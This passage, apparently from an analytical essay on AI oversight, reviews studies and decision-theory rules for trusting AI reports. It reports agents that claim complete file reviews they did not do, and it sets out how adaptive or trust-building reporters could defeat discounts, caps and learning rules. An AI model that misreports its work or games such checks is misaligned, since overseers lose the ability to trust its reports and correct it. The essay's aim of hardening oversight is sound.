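They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues as evidence that people often combine their own judgment with an AI's quite well. Where the AI was more accurate than people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone. Where people were more accurate, the two together did better than either alone. People in the second group of experiments therefore gained from advice that was worse than their own judgment, whereas a credulous overseer would have done worse with it.

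### What people are told about the adviser's motives

None of these experiments varied what judges knew about the AI's incentives. Neither did two other experiments from 2026, which compared people who got AI advice with people who got none.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 450 people decided how they would split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and others decided alone. The experimenters truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI. Neither kind of advice changed how people chose to split the money. Since there is no correct split, the experiment could not have shown whether advice made decisions worse.

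The other study is closer to an overseer's problem. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had money at stake. In the deploy-or-hold example, saying "I don't know" corresponds to holding the work back, so a report that replaces caution with a definite answer can lead the overseer to deploy work that should have been held.

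Cain and colleagues varied what people knew about an adviser's incentives in their coin-jar experiment, but the advisers were human and every estimator received advice. A direct test with AI could use three groups. One would decide without a report. The other two would read the same reports from a system trained to win approval, but one group would know this and the other would believe that the training rewarded accuracy. If the misinformed group did worse than the group without reports, and the informed group did not, the mistaken belief about training would be the likely cause.

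### How honestly current agents report their work

An overseer's risk also depends on how often AI systems misreport what they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files. The tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off. The agent is asked to say how it scoped its review, and nothing in the prompts pressures it to mislead. The files are short enough for every model to process all of them.

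Smyth and colleagues compared each agent's recorded actions with its final report. They counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appears only in that file. Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs with twelve models. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. It did not disclose the gap in another 27.5 per cent, and it admitted the gap in 19.6 per cent. A language model classified the reviews this way from the reports and the list of touched files.

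If an overseer assumes that an agent either finishes a review or admits that it hasn't, she will take every report without an admission as evidence of a complete review. Only 366 of the benchmark's 988 such reports (37 per cent) followed a complete review. An explicit claim to have reviewed everything would be true at most 47 per cent of the time, assuming the agent made that claim after every complete review.

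These figures are close to those in the deploy-or-hold example with a q of 0.8, since the agents failed to disclose 80.4 per cent of their incomplete reviews. After a report with no admitted gap, the overseer's belief that the review was complete should rise from 32 to 37 per cent. If she assumes honest completion, it rises to 100 per cent.

The table repeats this calculation for some of the models.

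| Model | Reviews that touched every file | Incomplete reviews with no admission | Chance that a review with no admitted gap was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 32% | 80% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 23% |
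| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, so its figures come from only 40 runs.

To measure how much skipped files matter, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection of files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4 per cent of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent. Across all reports that did not admit to an incomplete review, agents missed 45.4 per cent. An overseer who took these reports to be complete reviews would therefore expect agents to have missed about a third of the defects, but they missed nearly half.

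Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8 per cent, but they at least warned the reader. The defects an agent reports are useful to the overseer whatever it says about its coverage. But an overseer who concludes that there are no others makes the same mistake as one who takes silence for good news.

Smyth and colleagues did a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, either requiring or prohibiting the use of subagents, which are additional copies that take on part of a task. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews but not to more honest reports. When a review was still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose this in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

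Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, as in Lang and colleagues' analysis of RLHF, but they did not test this. They point out that OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, to try to reduce its false claims. The later GPT-5.6 models still failed to disclose 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

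OverclaimBench doesn't measure what overseers do with the reports, so it cannot show that the reports leave anyone worse off than having no report. An engineer who would otherwise have released the code unreviewed might still gain from a partial review, but one who would have checked it more carefully herself loses if the report replaces that check.

The rates may also be unusually high. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably lead agents to overclaim. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it, and the rates varied widely between tasks. An engineer who has mostly given an agent short jobs may therefore have good reason to trust its reports on those jobs, but she may have learned little about how far to trust its reports on long ones.

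## Rules for using reports that hold for many reporters

An overseer who can't work out an AI system's incentives could look for a rule for using its reports that doesn't depend on knowing those incentives. The rule should never leave her much worse off than she would be without reports, whichever reporter from a wide class she faces. Ignoring every report meets that standard but gains her nothing from honest reporters, so a useful rule must also keep much of the benefit when the reports are good.

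### Discounting every report

The simplest rule is to move only part of the way towards what a report says. Let x again be the right number of hours to leave an agent alone. Measure x and every report from the average job, so that the mean of x is 0, and let v be the variance of x. The reporter adds a fixed inflation β that the overseer doesn't know, and she chooses k times the reported figure. Her error is kβ − (1 − k)x, so her expected loss is

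(1 − k)²v + k²β².

The first term is the loss from ignoring part of the real variation between jobs, and the second comes from the remaining inflation. Without a report, she would lose v.

Suppose she knows only that β lies between −B and B. Her loss is then highest when β is −B or B, and setting k to v ÷ (v + B²) minimizes this worst-case loss. The resulting worst-case loss is vB² ÷ (v + B²), which is always below v. The table uses v = 1.

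| Largest inflation she allows for (B) | Share of the report she acts on (k) | Loss if the reporter is honest | Worst-case loss within the limit | Inflation at which the report becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (credulous) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 3.00 |

The rule leaves some room for error in B. The report does no harm as long as β² is at most v + 2B², so the true inflation can exceed the limit she assumed by at least 41 per cent. She also doesn't need to know the direction of the inflation, whereas an overseer who subtracts a fixed amount can do great damage by getting the direction wrong.

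The guarantee assumes that the inflation is unrelated to x. Suppose the overseer has set B at 2, and the reporter subtracts 2 hours when x is above average and adds 2 when it is below. The inflation never exceeds her limit, but the reports tend to fall on the wrong side of the average. If x is normally distributed, her expected loss is 1.31, which is higher than it would be with no report. A discount would be safe if it kept her estimate between her prior and the correct belief, but here the correct belief is often on the opposite side of her prior from the report.

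An adaptive reporter can defeat the discount, just as it can defeat a fixed subtraction. If it wants the action x + b and knows k, it reports (x + b) ÷ k. The overseer multiplies this by k and chooses x + b, so her loss is b² whatever k she picked. With B = 2, discounting holds her loss to 0.73 when the reporter has a fixed inflation of 1.5, but an adaptive reporter with a bias of 1.5 leaves her with a loss of 2.25.

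### Limiting what a report can change

A reporter that knows the overseer's rule effectively chooses her action from those that some report would lead her to take. The discount fails because the reporter can still get her to take any action. She can protect herself by deciding in advance which actions she will never take on the basis of a report.

Economists call this delegation, and its theory goes back to Bengt Holmström's work around 1980. A principal (here, the overseer) lets a better-informed agent (the reporter) choose, but only from a set of permitted actions. The simplest restriction is a cap. For example, the software that schedules checks on an AI agent could reject any waiting time above a fixed maximum.

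Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 day, and the reporter wants x + b. With a cap at c, it gets x + b or c, whichever is lower.

1. When x is below c − b, the cap doesn't bind, and the overseer loses b².
2. When x is higher, she waits for c and loses (c − x)².
3. Averaged over all x, her loss is (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³] ÷ 3, which is smallest at c = 1 − b.
4. At that cap her loss is b² − (4/3)b³. For any bias up to 0.5, this is no more than the no-report baseline of 1/12, or 0.083.

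*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) cites a 2009 result by Kováč and Mylovanov that this cap is the optimal rule when x is uniform and the overseer knows the bias. If she misjudges the bias, she sets the cap in the wrong place. The next table shows her loss when the true bias is 0.4.

| Bias she assumes | Cap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.117 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.088 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.078 |
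| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.079 |
| No report | – | 0.083 |

The reports become harmful once her estimate of the bias falls below about 0.24. Overestimating it is much safer. Any cap between 0.5 and 1 − b leaves her no worse off than the baseline, although a low cap discards some of what the reporter knows.

A cap of 0.5 is safe against an upward bias of any size. Without a report, the overseer would wait half a day, so under this cap the reporter can only shorten the wait. A reporter that prefers long waits will ask for a shorter one only if x + b is below 0.5. Since x is lower still, the request moves her wait closer to x. This holds for each job separately, so she doesn't need to know how x is distributed or whether the bias changes from job to job.

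The lower cap gives the scheduler a much larger loss when the bias is small. At b = 0.1, her loss is 0.046 with the cap at 0.5 and 0.009 with the cap at 0.9. She also has to know the direction of the bias. If the reporter actually prefers waits that are 0.4 days too short, the cap at 0.5 does nothing to stop it, and her loss is 0.12 even if she rules out negative waits.

In the deploy-or-hold example, suppose the reporter favours deployment. Under the same rule, an overseer who would hold without a report should ignore every "sound" label. An overseer who would deploy without a report can safely act on a "flawed" label.

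A cap also works better than reading the reports and then deciding. With b = 1/8 and a cap at 7/8, the overseer's expected loss is 0.013, compared with 0.036 for Crawford and Sobel's receiver. Dessein (2002) studied when delegation is better than advice of this kind, and how the answer depends on uncertainty about the agent's preferences.

The cap works only if the overseer grants every request below it unchanged. If the reporter asks for a wait of 0.6 days and she knows its bias is 1/8, she will be tempted to subtract the bias. If the reporter expects this, it will ask for more, which returns them to Crawford and Sobel's game. A scheduler that automatically applies the requested wait, up to the maximum, removes the temptation.

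### When the overseer doesn't know which jobs to expect

A single cap isn't always the best set of permitted actions. In Jia's example, the agent's bias is 0.1 and the right action is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, so the agent wants 0.5 or 1. If the principal permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent picks the right action each time because it is the nearer of the two to what the agent wants. The best cap, 0.9, lets the agent choose 0.5 when the right action is 0.4, for an average loss of 0.005. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions under which a single interval of permitted actions is best and conditions under which two separate intervals are best. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) had already shown that the single-interval conditions are necessary and sufficient.

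These conditions depend on how often each state occurs, which an overseer may not know for a new kind of work. Jia studies a principal who knows only the average state and wants the best guaranteed result across all distributions with that average. As long as the average exceeds the bias, the best rule is to draw a cap at random and tell the agent the cap before it chooses. Any fixed cap performs badly under some distribution, and a random cap is less exposed to any one such distribution. Iqbal and Rainforth make a similar point about collecting data for someone else's use. Randomising can improve the worst case, though not the average result under known conditions.

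*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the principal doesn't even know the average. She knows only that x is between 0 and 1, and she judges a rule by its expected loss in the worst state. The best non-random rule is either to give the agent complete freedom, with a worst loss of b², or to always choose 1/2, with a worst loss of 1/4.

The principal does better by randomising. Suppose b = 1/2. With probability 1/3 the principal permits only the action 1/4, and otherwise the agent may choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The fixed action works well when x is low, and the range works well when x is high. The worst expected loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16.

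The best rule He and colleagues find lowers it further, to 0.166. The rule always permits one low default action, always forbids a range just above it, and sometimes permits an interval of higher actions with random limits. The forbidden range stops the agent from drifting up from the default in small steps, so the agent leaves the default only when x is high enough to justify a large move.

As He and colleagues prove, the rule designed for a bias of exactly b is still optimal when the principal knows only that the bias is upward and at most b. It gives the same guarantee for every smaller upward bias, including one that varies with the state. When the bias is known to grow with the state and is small in the lowest states, both He and colleagues and *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) find that the best rule lets the agent take its preferred action in low states.

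A rule with a good worst case can still do worse on average than the overseer's own baseline, though. With b = 0.4, the rule loses at most 0.126 in any state, while an overseer who always chose 1/2 could lose 0.25. But if x is uniform, the rule loses 0.116 on average by He and colleagues' formulas, while always choosing 1/2 loses only 0.083. An overseer who knows roughly what her jobs are like is safer with a low cap.

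Uncertainty about the reporter's preferences can also make the best rule simpler. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) study principals who are unsure of both the state and the agent's preferences. When the action is a single number, at least one of the best sets of permitted actions by their worst-case standard is always an interval. They also find that uncertainty about preferences can justify giving the agent more freedom.

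### Clipping extreme reports

A cap can apply to beliefs as well as actions. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser who is honest with a known probability α and can otherwise send any message. The decision-maker wants the highest payoff she can guarantee, so she plans for the most harmful messages a dishonest adviser could send. Because she can ignore the adviser, her guaranteed payoff is never lower than what she would get alone.

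Dworczak and Smolin prove that the decision-maker's best rule is to choose a *trust region*, a set of beliefs that she accepts at face value when the adviser reports them. If a report falls outside the region, she replaces it with the belief on the region's edge that serves her best if the report is true. A dishonest adviser therefore can't move her belief beyond that edge.

Their main example is a doctor who decides whether to order more tests for a patient. She has her own evidence, and an AI system reports the probability that the patient is ill. Before seeing any evidence, she thinks illness and health are equally likely, and she loses the same amount from either mistake. The two sources are equally informative, and each is equally likely to produce any probability between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the trust region depends only on α.

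| Probability that the AI is honest | Reports she accepts at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

Suppose α is 0.75, the AI reports 0.95, and the doctor's own evidence suggests a probability of 0.2. If she trusted the AI completely, the combined probability would be 0.83 and she would order the tests. The rule lowers the AI's figure to 0.64, which reduces the combined probability to 0.31, so she doesn't order them. A near-certain report therefore counts as moderately strong evidence, and she needs some support from her own examination before acting on it.

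Dworczak and Smolin show that a decision-maker with only two possible actions and no evidence of her own should accept either every report or none. In the deploy-or-hold example, following an honest system gains 0.6 per job, and following the most harmful one, which swaps the two labels, loses 1.2. Following the labels therefore guarantees 0.6α − 1.2(1 − α), which is positive only if α is above 2/3. If the loss from flawed work rises from 3 to 12, α must be above 0.89.

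The threshold can be much lower when the adviser can say many different things. Suppose exactly one of ten modules is faulty, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and the adviser names a module. To make the advice worthless, a dishonest adviser would have to name each sound module as often as an honest one names the faulty module. It can do this only if α is at most (1 − α) ÷ 9, which means α is at most one in ten. Above that, the named module is always more likely to be faulty than any other. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N states, the threshold at which advice becomes valuable in some decision lies between 1/N and 1/2.

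The rule reduces the overseer's model of the reporter to a single number, α, but she can still get α wrong. In the deploy-or-hold example, if she thinks α is 0.8, she follows the labels and expects at least 0.24 per job. If α is really 0.5, she could lose 0.3.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI that decides which patients to treat and may be aligned with the designer or working against them. The designer can't check individual decisions but can fix the share of patients treated in each group. A similar quota would help in the deploy-or-hold example. Suppose the overseer knows that 60 per cent of the work is sound, and deploys exactly 60 per cent of a large batch, with the system choosing which jobs. An honest system still earns her 0.6 per job. The most harmful system has to include some sound work to fill the quota, so she loses 1.0 per job instead of 1.2, and the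 required α falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

The quota works better against a system that only wants as much of its work deployed as possible. Such a system gains nothing by calling flawed work "sound", because that can't increase the number of deployments. But the overseer needs to know what share of the work is sound. If only half is sound, even an honest system has to include flawed jobs to reach 60 per cent, and her payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

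Fudenberg and Liang's designer can also restrict the information the AI receives. Data that helps an aligned AI find patients who would benefit from treatment also helps a misaligned AI find patients it would harm. A designer who worries enough about the worst case relies on the AI only for groups in which treatment helps about half the patients. For groups in which treatment rarely helps, the designer may withhold data that strongly predicts harm, but never needs to withhold data that strongly predicts success.

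### Learning which rule to use from outcomes

An overseer who sees outcomes can also use the reporter's record to decide how much to rely on it. She scores two options, "follow the report" and "ignore the report", by the total payoff each would have earned on past jobs. On each new job she picks an option at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(η × score), where the constant η determines how quickly she reacts.

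Let T be the number of jobs, R the largest difference between the two options' payoffs on any one job, and G the higher of the two options' total payoffs. A standard argument shows that her total can fall only a limited amount below G.

1. Let W be the sum of the two weights exp(η × score). It starts at 2 and ends at exp(ηG) or more, so ln W rises by at least ηG − ln 2.
2. On each job, ln W rises by at most η times her expected payoff plus η²R²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about bounded random quantities.
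3. Adding up over all jobs, her expected total is at most (ln 2)/η + ηTR²/8 below G.
4. Setting η to √(8 ln 2 ÷ T) ÷ R makes this limit R√(T ln 2 ÷ 2), or about 0.59R√T.

The shortfall is called *regret*. Its average per job shrinks towards zero as T grows, so economists and computer scientists call such a rule a no-regret rule. In the deploy-or-hold example, ignoring the report means holding every job for a payoff of 0, and R is 3.

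| Jobs | Largest expected shortfall in total | Per job |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 56 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 177 | 0.018 |

If the reporter labels everything "sound", a credulous overseer loses about 600 over 1,000 jobs, and the overseer who keeps re-estimating the reporter's error rate loses about 333. The learning rule loses about 30 before it almost stops following the labels. If the reporter is honest, the learning rule earns about 570 of the possible 600.

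The guarantee needs no model of the reporter because the argument assumes nothing about the reporting strategy. It holds even if the reporter knows the rule and picks each report to do the most damage. The overseer can also add other options, such as discounting reports or following them only on certain kinds of job. With N options, ln N replaces ln 2, so going from two options to sixteen only doubles the limit.

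Against an adaptive reporter, the rule still keeps the overseer close to the no-report baseline, because holding everything would have earned 0 whatever the reporter said. The guarantee's other comparison, with following every report, uses the reports she actually received. The reporter might have behaved better or worse towards someone who always followed it, and she can't tell which from her scores.

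Most research on no-regret learners and strategic senders gives the learner more information about the sender than an overseer has. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) drops the usual assumption that both sides share the same prior about the state, and relies instead on the agent's ability to learn. Its analysis covers a sender persuading a receiver. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) takes the same approach to persuasion with two states. In both papers, the receiver sees the sender's signalling policy before acting. These results help an overseer who understands the reporter but doesn't know how often its work is flawed, which is close to the opposite of the problem here.

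### Checking whether reported probabilities are accurate

When a system reports probabilities, the overseer can check their *calibration* against outcomes. The reports are perfectly calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the jobs rated at 80 per cent turn out to be sound. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, cite a well-established result that someone who takes nearly calibrated predictions at face value has little regret. The overseer can therefore safely trust the predictions of any calibrated reporter, whatever its motives.

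Calibration doesn't make the reports useful, however. Suppose a system knows which jobs are sound and wants as many deployed as possible. It can report 75 per cent for every sound job and half of the flawed ones, and 0 for the rest. In every hundred jobs, it then rates 80 at 75 per cent, and 60 of those are sound, so its reports are perfectly calibrated. The overseer's threshold for deploying a job is also 75 per cent, so she deploys all 80 and earns nothing on average.

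Such a system can do some harm if its reports are slightly miscalibrated. The calibration error is the average gap between the reported probability and the true frequency for that report. In this example, the overseer's payoff can fall below the baseline by at most four times the error, because each percentage point changes her payoff from deploying by 0.04. With an average error of two percentage points, the system could rate 57 per cent of its flawed work at 75 per cent, and she would lose 0.08 per job.

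Feng and Tang work out how a predictor with its own aims would use a small allowance of calibration error. When its payoff depends only on the prediction and the response to it, the best plan is to make its highest predictions too high and its lowest too low, while keeping those in the middle accurate. Dworczak and Smolin's trust region clips reports at both ends, so it would reduce this kind of error too, although the adviser in their model has different aims from Feng and Tang's predictor.

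### What a good record cannot protect against

Both scoring and calibration depend on outcome feedback. To score the option of following the report, the overseer must know what would have happened on jobs where she ignored it. She learns nothing from work she held back despite a "sound" label unless she inspects it. She could inspect a random sample and scale up the results, but she would learn more slowly and the limit on her shortfall would be higher. Hidden flaws are a greater problem, because she would record them as successes.

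A reporter can also earn trust to exploit it later. Suppose it is honest for 500 jobs and then labels everything "sound" for another 500. Following it yields a gain of about 300 in the first half and a loss of about 300 in the second. The learning rule barely reacts until the earlier gains are gone, so the overseer ends up with roughly no net benefit from the reporter's honesty. The guarantee still holds because she is close to the baseline.

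If stakes vary, one false report can cause a far larger loss. After 1,000 honest jobs, the rule follows the reporter almost every time. Suppose the next job is flawed, the system labels it "sound", and the overseer loses 5,000 by deploying it. That is nearly nine times what she has earned so far. With R at 5,000, the limit on her shortfall is about 93,000, which is too high to protect her. She could allow for such a loss when she first chooses η, but then 1,000 ordinary jobs would hardly affect her choices. She would still follow the reporter about half the time, whether or not it had been honest, and would lose about 2,500 on average on the last job.

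Overseers could score small and large jobs separately, so that a good record on routine work can't justify a risky release, but large jobs may be too rare for the system to build up a record on them. A cap on what any one report can authorise is more reliable. If no report can lead to a loss of more than 3, the table's limits apply again, and the system can't do more damage than that on the next job, even after a thousand honest reports.

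## Protocols that check the claim instead of trusting the reporter

A cap limits the harm one false report can do, but the overseer still trusts the reporter below the cap. She could instead approve a claim only if it passes a test that false claims rarely pass. Her decision would then depend less on the reporter's motives and more on the quality of the test.

### How much auditing is enough

In the deploy-or-hold example, suppose the overseer audits some of the jobs labelled "sound", holds any job in which she finds a flaw, and deploys the rest. Let c be the overall probability that she catches a flawed job labelled "sound". Before the cost of the audits, her expected payoff is

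0.6 − 1.2q(1 − c).

Her worst case is a reporter that labels everything "sound", which leaves her with 1.2c − 0.6. If c is at least 0.5, she does no worse than the baseline for any value of q, even if she believes every label that her audits don't disprove. With other stakes, c has to be at least 1 − pG ÷ ((1 − p)L), which is one minus the break-even q for a credulous overseer. If the loss from flawed work rises from 3 to 12, the required c rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

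The catch rate is c = rd, where r is the share of "sound" jobs she audits and d is the chance that an audit exposes an existing flaw. If each audit costs k and never flags sound work as flawed, she is safe against every reporter when r(1.2d − k) is at least 0.6.

| Chance that an audit exposes a flaw (d) | Cost of an audit (k) | Share of "sound" jobs she must audit | Payoff with an honest reporter |
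|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 70% | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 97% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Not possible | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 86% | 0.34 |

The baseline of 0 assumes that she would hold every job if she had no report. But if she can audit, she does better to audit every job and deploy those that pass. If a perfect audit lowers her payoff by 0.1, this gives her an average payoff of 0.5 per job without any report. If she relies on the labels and audits 55 per cent of the "sound" jobs, her average payoff is about 0.57(1 − q), which is less than 0.5 once q exceeds 0.12. By this stricter standard, a report does harm when relying on it leads her to audit too little. She can avoid that harm by auditing every "sound" job, but the report then spares her only the audits of jobs labelled "flawed".

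A reporter may also respond to audits by mislabeling more flawed work. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) represents fact-checking as a chance c that the true message replaces a false one, which in effect lowers q, the share of flawed work labeled "sound", to q(1 − c). Suppose the reporter wants as much work deployed as possible, and the overseer knows both q and c. She deploys work labeled "sound" unless an audit shows it is flawed, as long as q(1 − c) is at most 0.5. Without audits, the reporter can mislabel half of the flawed work. With c at 0.25, it can mislabel two thirds and she will still deploy, so she earns 0 in both cases. The reporter can no longer fully offset the audits once c exceeds 0.5, because q cannot exceed 1.

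A sender's truthfulness can also depend on how readily a detector raises the alarm. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) studies a sender whose lies sometimes give off evidence. When the sender randomizes its messages, they follow the truth more closely if the detector is aggressive, meaning quick to raise the alarm, than if it is conservative.

The overseer still has to assume how many flaws her audits catch. Suppose she audits every job reported as "sound", and auditing doesn't reduce her payoff. She thinks the audits catch 70 per cent of the flaws, so she expects to gain 0.24 per job even with the worst reporter. If they really catch 30 per cent, she loses 0.24 per job with that reporter. More audits of the same kind can't help, because they can't detect the remaining flaws.

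An overseer can estimate how often an audit catches flaws by planting some, as Smyth and colleagues did to test agents that review files. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those an AI system leaves. The catch rate can also fall if developers reward work for passing the audit, as Wen and colleagues showed in a programming experiment.

### Questioning the reporter until the evidence is strong enough

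Some claims are too large to audit in one go. Complexity theorists model this situation as an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The verifier should usually accept true claims and, whatever the prover does, seldom accept false ones. In the classical model, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt this model to a person who questions a language model and may get a check wrong.

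Before questioning starts, the overseer specifies the claim, the records it refers to, the maximum number of rounds, and δ, the largest chance of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate.

1. She sets an evidence value to 1, and the model gives its first answer.
2. She chooses a check, the model supplies the details she asks for, and she carries out the check.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim.
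4. If it passes, she divides the evidence value by w, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would pass this check.
5. She accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if she runs out of rounds first.

She can also ask for explanations. These use up rounds but don't change the evidence value, so the model gains nothing from a fluent answer alone.

The limit w has to allow for her own mistakes. If a correctly executed check exposes a false claim with probability at least d, and she executes it correctly with probability at least h, then w = 1 − hd. This assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always passes the false claim.

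Zhang and colleagues prove that the overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ. When the claim is false, each check divides the evidence value by w with probability at most w, and otherwise sets it to 0. Its expected value therefore never rises above 1. Because the evidence value is also never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The same inequality limited the Bayes factor in Ko's model. The result holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything she has asked, and the rounds don't have to be independent.

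Accepting true claims is harder to guarantee. A true claim is accepted if, in every round needed, the model answers adequately and the overseer executes the check correctly, so the chance of acceptance is at least the product of those probabilities across the rounds. Each extra round protects the overseer against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

### When the checks are strong enough

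The protocol works well when a single check is likely to expose a false claim. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. Multiplying them by hand takes a lot of work, but Rusins Freivalds found a short check in 1977. The overseer picks a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column. However the other entries of t are chosen, at most one of the two possible values for the entry matching that column makes A(Bt) equal Ct. Each check therefore exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

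Zhang and colleagues work through an example with 20 × 20 matrices, using arithmetic modulo 101. They want at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a wrong product and at most a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a correct one. They assume the reviewer performs each short check correctly about 99 per cent of the time and a full multiplication correctly 94 per cent of the time.

| Review | Chance of accepting a wrong product, at most | Chance of accepting a right product, at least |
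|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five short checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five short checks meet both targets. With four, the reviewer would accept too many wrong products, and with six, the reviewer would reject too many right ones. But this advantage depends on the reviewer's assumed reliability. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets, and the reviewer would reject fewer right products than with the short checks.

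The other main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker appears in two places at once, and checks one at random in each round. With 100 requirements, a schedule that breaks one of them fails a given check only one time in a hundred. If she executes nine checks in ten correctly and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting such a schedule (δ = 0.05), she needs 332 passes in a row. If she draws at random in only a fifth of the rounds and otherwise follows up whatever looks suspicious, she needs 1,663, because the theorem counts only the random checks. With either design, the theorem guarantees only a near-zero chance of accepting a correct schedule, so she would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

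Suppose the overseer in the deploy-or-hold example deploys only the jobs that such a protocol accepts. If the protocol has the error rates of the five short checks and the model answers properly, she earns at least 0.6 × 0.911 − 1.2 × 0.033, or about 0.51, even if the model claims that every job is sound. If the model sabotages the checks on sound work and some flawed work is accepted, she could end up below the baseline, but by at most 1.2 × 0.033, or about 0.04. This maximum loss grows in proportion to the stakes, so she should choose a smaller δ for more dangerous work. Each additional Freivalds-style check roughly halves δ.

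### What the reviewer still has to assume

The limit on the chance of accepting a false claim holds even if the model is dishonest, but the guarantee for true claims requires the model to answer adequately. Both depend on the overseer's checking, and she can be wrong about h or d. If she thinks she carries out 99 per cent of the matrix checks correctly and the true figure is 80 per cent, the limit on the chance of accepting a wrong product after five checks rises from 3 to 8 per cent. If the true figure is 50 per cent, the limit is 24 per cent.

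The value of h has to hold at every point in the exchange, including when a model gives accurate answers in a form that makes the check harder, so an average success rate from other people or other tasks would not settle it. Zhang and colleagues have no measurements of human reviewers, and they cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues as a warning. Judges in that experiment, who each saw only one step of an argument, caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

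An error about d can be worse. If the organiser's list leaves out a kind of conflict, a schedule with only that kind of conflict passes every correctly executed check, and more rounds only make her more confident. The bound also applies to the claim as she has formalised it, so a schedule may meet every listed requirement and still be impossible to follow.

For most claims about an AI system's work, nobody knows d. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model gave an answer and a second model questioned the first before deciding whether to accept it. The second model chose its own questions and followed no threshold rule, so the simulations test free questioning rather than the theorem.

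In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told about this, accepted 6.1 per cent of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1 per cent when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance.

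The same pair did much worse on harder questions, even though Sonnet was trying to answer correctly this time. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of the wrong first answers unchanged and 25 per cent of the right ones, so its acceptance should have made an overseer less confident in an answer. A stronger pair did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 37 per cent of wrong answers and 73 per cent of right ones. Questioning therefore helps only if the questioner can recognise a bad reply, and an overseer who overestimates that ability is again relying on the reporter.

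### Debate as a check by an opponent

In debate, a second AI system does part of the checking. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument herself, as long as the opponent finds it and she can understand the objection.

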